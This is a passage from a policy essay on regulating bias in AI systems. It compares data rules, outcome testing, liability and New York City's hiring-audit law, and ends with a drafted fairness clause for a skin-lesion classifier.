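A data-level rule applies before anyone is hurt, and it gives an engineer a definite task. An engineer ordered to "reduce the gap in sensitivity" has to guess why the gap exists, which isn't necessary if the order is to photograph 800 more patients with dark skin. In the Stanford experiment, training DeepDerm on new photographs closed its gap after fairness methods applied to the old photographs had failed.

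The main objection is that an order to collect more data may not address the cause of the model's errors. If doctors mislabelled the cancers, or the clinics' cameras are poor, the provider could spend a year collecting data on those 800 patients and help nobody. Alloula and colleagues found that a group's scarcity in the training data did not predict whether adding more of its data would help. A drafter can answer this by making the order depend on a test of the model and a check of the labels, but the rule then depends on results as well as data.

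One process rule can cover exam marking, hiring and cancer detection, since each developer chooses the analysis that suits its product. Process rules can also expose faults that counting the people in a dataset would not reveal. For example, such a rule would have required the developer of the American health-care tool that used cost as a stand-in for sickness to write that assumption down, and a reader could then have challenged it. A breach is also easy to prove when the developer has not produced the required analysis.

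Colorado's 2024 AI law took this approach. It required companies that develop or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that met a list of duties, such as impact assessments, would be presumed to have taken that care. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law, and its text may have changed since.

Such a presumption rewards companies for thorough documentation, whether or not the tool is fair. The usual response is to require evidence that lets an outsider rerun the test, such as the script that produced the figures and a pass mark that the company recorded before counting. European bank supervision shows that this can work, since each bank chooses its own tests of representativeness and must defend them. But the ECB needed 200 on-site investigations to find out which banks had done this properly, and few AI authorities will have the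 staff for that.

### Testing results instead

The best-known argument for outcome testing comes from *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022), which examines American lenders that use machine learning to set interest rates. Fair-lending law mostly concerns which facts about a borrower go into the decision, and forbids some of them, such as race. Using a set of mortgage applications, Gillis showed that software could infer forbidden facts from the remaining ones. It could predict an applicant's age and marital status from the other entries, and it could predict race better from ordinary credit information than from postcodes. In one simulation, prices differed less between racial groups when the algorithm was allowed to use race, because the same fact can mean different things for different groups.

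Gillis uses "inputs" to mean facts about each borrower, not the make-up of the training data. She mentions unrepresentative training data only as a separate cause of bias, so her evidence does not show that rules on training data fail. Her reasoning still applies to those rules, because an inspector who examines 10,000 training photographs cannot tell how the finished classifier will assess a patient.

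Her alternative has three steps:

1. The lender chooses its data and algorithm and produces a pricing rule.
2. The regulator applies that rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers, which it can keep secret so that the lender cannot prepare for the test.
3. The regulator compares the prices. It can ask whether similar borrowers from different groups pay the same, or whether the new rule widens the gaps that existed under the lender's older method.

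Testing an algorithm before it is used answers the complaint that outcome tests come too late. A loan officer's prices are unknown until customers receive them, but an algorithm's pricing rule exists before the first loan, and a medical classifier exists before its first patient. American regulators have tried something similar. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that Upstart, an online lender, had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one. In 2020 the bureau required Upstart to report how accurate its predictions were for each group.

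Gillis sets no pass mark, and she accepts that deciding who counts as "similar" is a value judgement. Suppose one group pays 6% interest and another 5%, and the gap disappears among people with the same credit score. The lender passes if the regulator treats the score as a fair reason to charge more. If the score reflects past discrimination, the lender then passes even though the gap results from that discrimination.

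Bartlett, Morse and colleagues take the opposite side in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, arguing that policies aimed at outputs may make illegitimate discrimination easier or may call for corrections that American courts would probably reject. For example, a lender that adjusts its prices until two racial groups pay the same average has to treat people differently by race. They propose a statistical test of each input, which should stop a model from systematically penalising members of protected groups who are qualified on the trait that legitimately matters. Gillis's test avoids part of their objection because it does not require equal averages. Both proposals concern the facts a model uses about a person, so neither would reveal that the classifier had learned from too few photographs.

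Outcome testing also requires representative data, because a regulator's hypothetical borrowers or test patients must resemble the real ones. This requirement is easier to meet in a test set than in training data, because the regulator can calculate in advance how many cases it needs, as with the 492 photographs of dark skin in the earlier example.

For a very small group, even a test set may be too hard to collect. Measuring sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes 62 cancers. If the group makes up 0.5% of adults and one lesion in ten is malignant, an unselected sample would need 124,000 patients to include that many cancers from the group. A regulator can pool cases from several countries and years. If it can't, it should make the provider tell doctors that nobody knows how well the tool works on the group.

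A poorly worded outcome rule can also cause harm. If the rule limits the gap in sensitivity between skin tones to 10 percentage points, a provider can comply by making the classifier miss more cancers on light skin. A minimum sensitivity for each group removes that option, but it lets the gap remain if every group meets the minimum.

### Leaving it to liability

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would drop most of the advance duties in drafts of the AI Act. They considered the strict data criteria of the 2021 proposal incompatible with statistics. They argue that a developer can judge whether data is representative or free of errors only if it already knows the truth about the population, which changes over time. Some of the necessary records are behind paywalls or protected by privacy law. A company that must always work from perfect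 data may decide not to build the system. The softer wording of the final Act answers part of this criticism.

They would instead make companies liable for harmful results, and divide that liability according to where a data problem comes from and how often the system is updated.

| Source of the data problem | System released once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as missing records or a changing world | Developer | Developer |
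| Strategic behaviour, such as users gaming the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

One example is a car park that reads number plates. If the country changes its plates, the developer has to update the software, but if a driver uses a fake plate, the car park's operator bears the loss. By the same reasoning, the provider would be liable for the classifier's shortage of dark-skin photographs, because the shortage arises from who visits clinics.

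Kretschmer and colleagues expect liability to improve data without officials having to define "representative". A company that may have to pay for a harmful result needs to know what its data contained and how to retrain the model. Under their proposal, developers could escape liability only by disclosing enough about their inputs. The proposal would also ban developers of continuously updated systems from using contracts to pass the duty to correct unlawful results to their customers. That ban would help a start-up that builds a hiring tool on a large company's language model.

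Liability depends on victims to bring claims, and they may never learn that the software failed them. Those who do find out must prove that better data would have changed their result. Suppose the classifier catches 60 of every 100 cancers on dark skin and would have caught the same 60 and another 15 with better data. The provider's neglect then caused the classifier to miss 15 of the 40 cancers it missed, but no patient can show that theirs was one of the 15. Each has a 37.5% chance of being among them. A court that asks whether better data would "more likely than not" have caught the patient's cancer would therefore reject all 40 claims.

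Legislators can make it easier for victims to prove their claims. When Kretschmer and colleagues wrote, the European Commission had proposed two directives, one to make developers liable for defective AI and one to give victims access to evidence and have courts presume a causal link. The EU adopted a version of the first in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the second in 2025. A clear data-level rule could also help patients in court, because a provider that had broken it would find it harder to deny fault.

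### New York's experiment with hiring tools

New York City has required outcome measurements since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to replace or "substantially assist" human decisions on hiring and promotion. They must pay an independent auditor for a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

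impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

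For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about warehouses or restaurants.

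The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software counts. Two companies can use the same tool, and only the one that gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor has to publish an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", since an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

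Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below that. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

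Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found problems with the test data in many of them:

- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants.
- 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. One auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function.
- Employers may rely on pooled data from other users of the same tool, so an employer's audit might include few or none of its own applicants.

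Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 of 120 and their ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced them instead, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

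The measure can also miss disparities in whom an employer selects. For tools that give scores, auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers might interview eight men and two women, a ratio of 0.25. Auditors may also leave out any group with less than 2% of the data. A fifth of the ratios in the 2024 study were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous applicants.

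Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system for enforcing the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

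The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new analytics division, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. Tougher enforcement would produce more audits, but the law would still set no pass mark, and employers could still argue that their software falls outside it. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still cited Local Law 144 in September as the city's rule on these tools.

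Drafters can learn from this to define who the rule covers, specify the test data as carefully as the metric, and make the consequences of hiding a bad result worse than those of publishing it.

### A model clause for the classifier

The clause below is an example for the invented skin-lesion classifier, and no legislature has adopted it. It sets firm requirements for the test data and the results, and regulates the training data only when the results are poor.

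1. The classifier is for all adults in every country where the provider sells it. The auditor tests it separately on three skin-tone groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10 of the Monk scale.
2. The testing data for each group must include at least 246 cancers and 246 harmless lesions, each from a different patient. A biopsy must confirm every cancer. A biopsy or a year of follow-up must confirm every harmless lesion.
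3. The notified body appoints the auditor, who draws these cases at random from complete lists of the lesions photographed at five or more clinics that supplied no training data. The clinics must deposit their lists before the draw.
4. In each group, the 95% range for the share of cancers that the classifier catches must lie above 70%. The same applies to the share of harmless lesions that it recognises as harmless.
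5. If a group fails paragraph 4, the provider must check that group's training labels against biopsies. It must then add new patients from the group to the training data until the group passes or further patients no longer reduce the error.
6. Until a group satisfies paragraphs 2 and 4, the software must not score photographs of patients in that group, and the provider must state this in its instructions and advertisements. The authority may fine a provider that breaches this paragraph.

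Paragraph 4 uses the bottom of the range instead of the measured rate, so uncertainty counts against the provider, much as it does against a bank under a margin of conservatism. The table shows why paragraph 2 requires as many as 246 cancers.

| Cancers tested in the group | Fewest the classifier must catch | Chance of passing if it really catches 80% | Chance of passing if it really catches 70% |
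|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 79 | 65% | 3% |
| 246 | 187 | 95% | 2% |
| 400 | 298 | over 99% | 3% |

A good classifier would nearly always fail a test with 20 cancers but nearly always pass one with 246, which a poor classifier would still rarely pass. The invented provider could keep selling its tool for light and medium skin if the tool passed for those groups, but the software would not score dark skin. To lift that restriction, the auditor would need the records of about 24,600 patients, if the clinics' patients have the same mix of skin tones as the population and one lesion in ten is malignant. The auditor would need fewer records from clinics with many dark-skinned patients.

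### Where the clause is still weak

The clause meets the first of the five conditions, a defined target, by tying the population to the provider's sales. But that population is all adults, while the test sample is people who came to a clinic. The clause also leaves out sex and age, because no provider could soon find 246 cancers for every combination of traits.

Counts and rates meet the second condition because they can be measured, although two assessors may disagree about whether a patient's skin is shade 7 or 8.

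The clause fixes its thresholds in advance, as the third condition requires, but the choice of 70% is political. A classifier that caught 68% of the cancers on dark skin would fail, although the dermatologists in the Stanford test caught only 59%, so some patients would lose a tool that does better than the doctors they see. The clause can also fail a sound product by chance. A classifier whose true rates are both 80% in all three groups faces six tests, and it would fail at least one about a quarter of the time. Testing 400 cases of each kind instead of 246 cuts that risk to about 2%.

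Verification, the fourth condition, is better protected than in New York, because the notified body chooses the auditor and the provider never handles the sample. The weak point is the clinics' records, which contain only the cancers that doctors found. If doctors find 59% of the cancers on dark skin, and the classifier catches 85% of those but only 40% of the ones doctors miss, the audit would report a sensitivity of 85% when the true figure is 67%. A year of follow-up will reveal some of the missed cancers, but not those of patients who never come back.

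The fifth condition is a consequence. An authority can easily prove that the software scored a photograph it should have refused. But someone at the clinic has to enter the patient's skin tone, and a nurse who wants a result can enter a lighter shade. The yearly check of submitted photographs, suggested earlier, would show how often that happens.

The clause also depends on biopsies, which give the auditor a correct answer to check the classifier against. Hiring has no equivalent, so an auditor there can compare selection rates, as in New York, but cannot measure how many good candidates from each group the tool missed.
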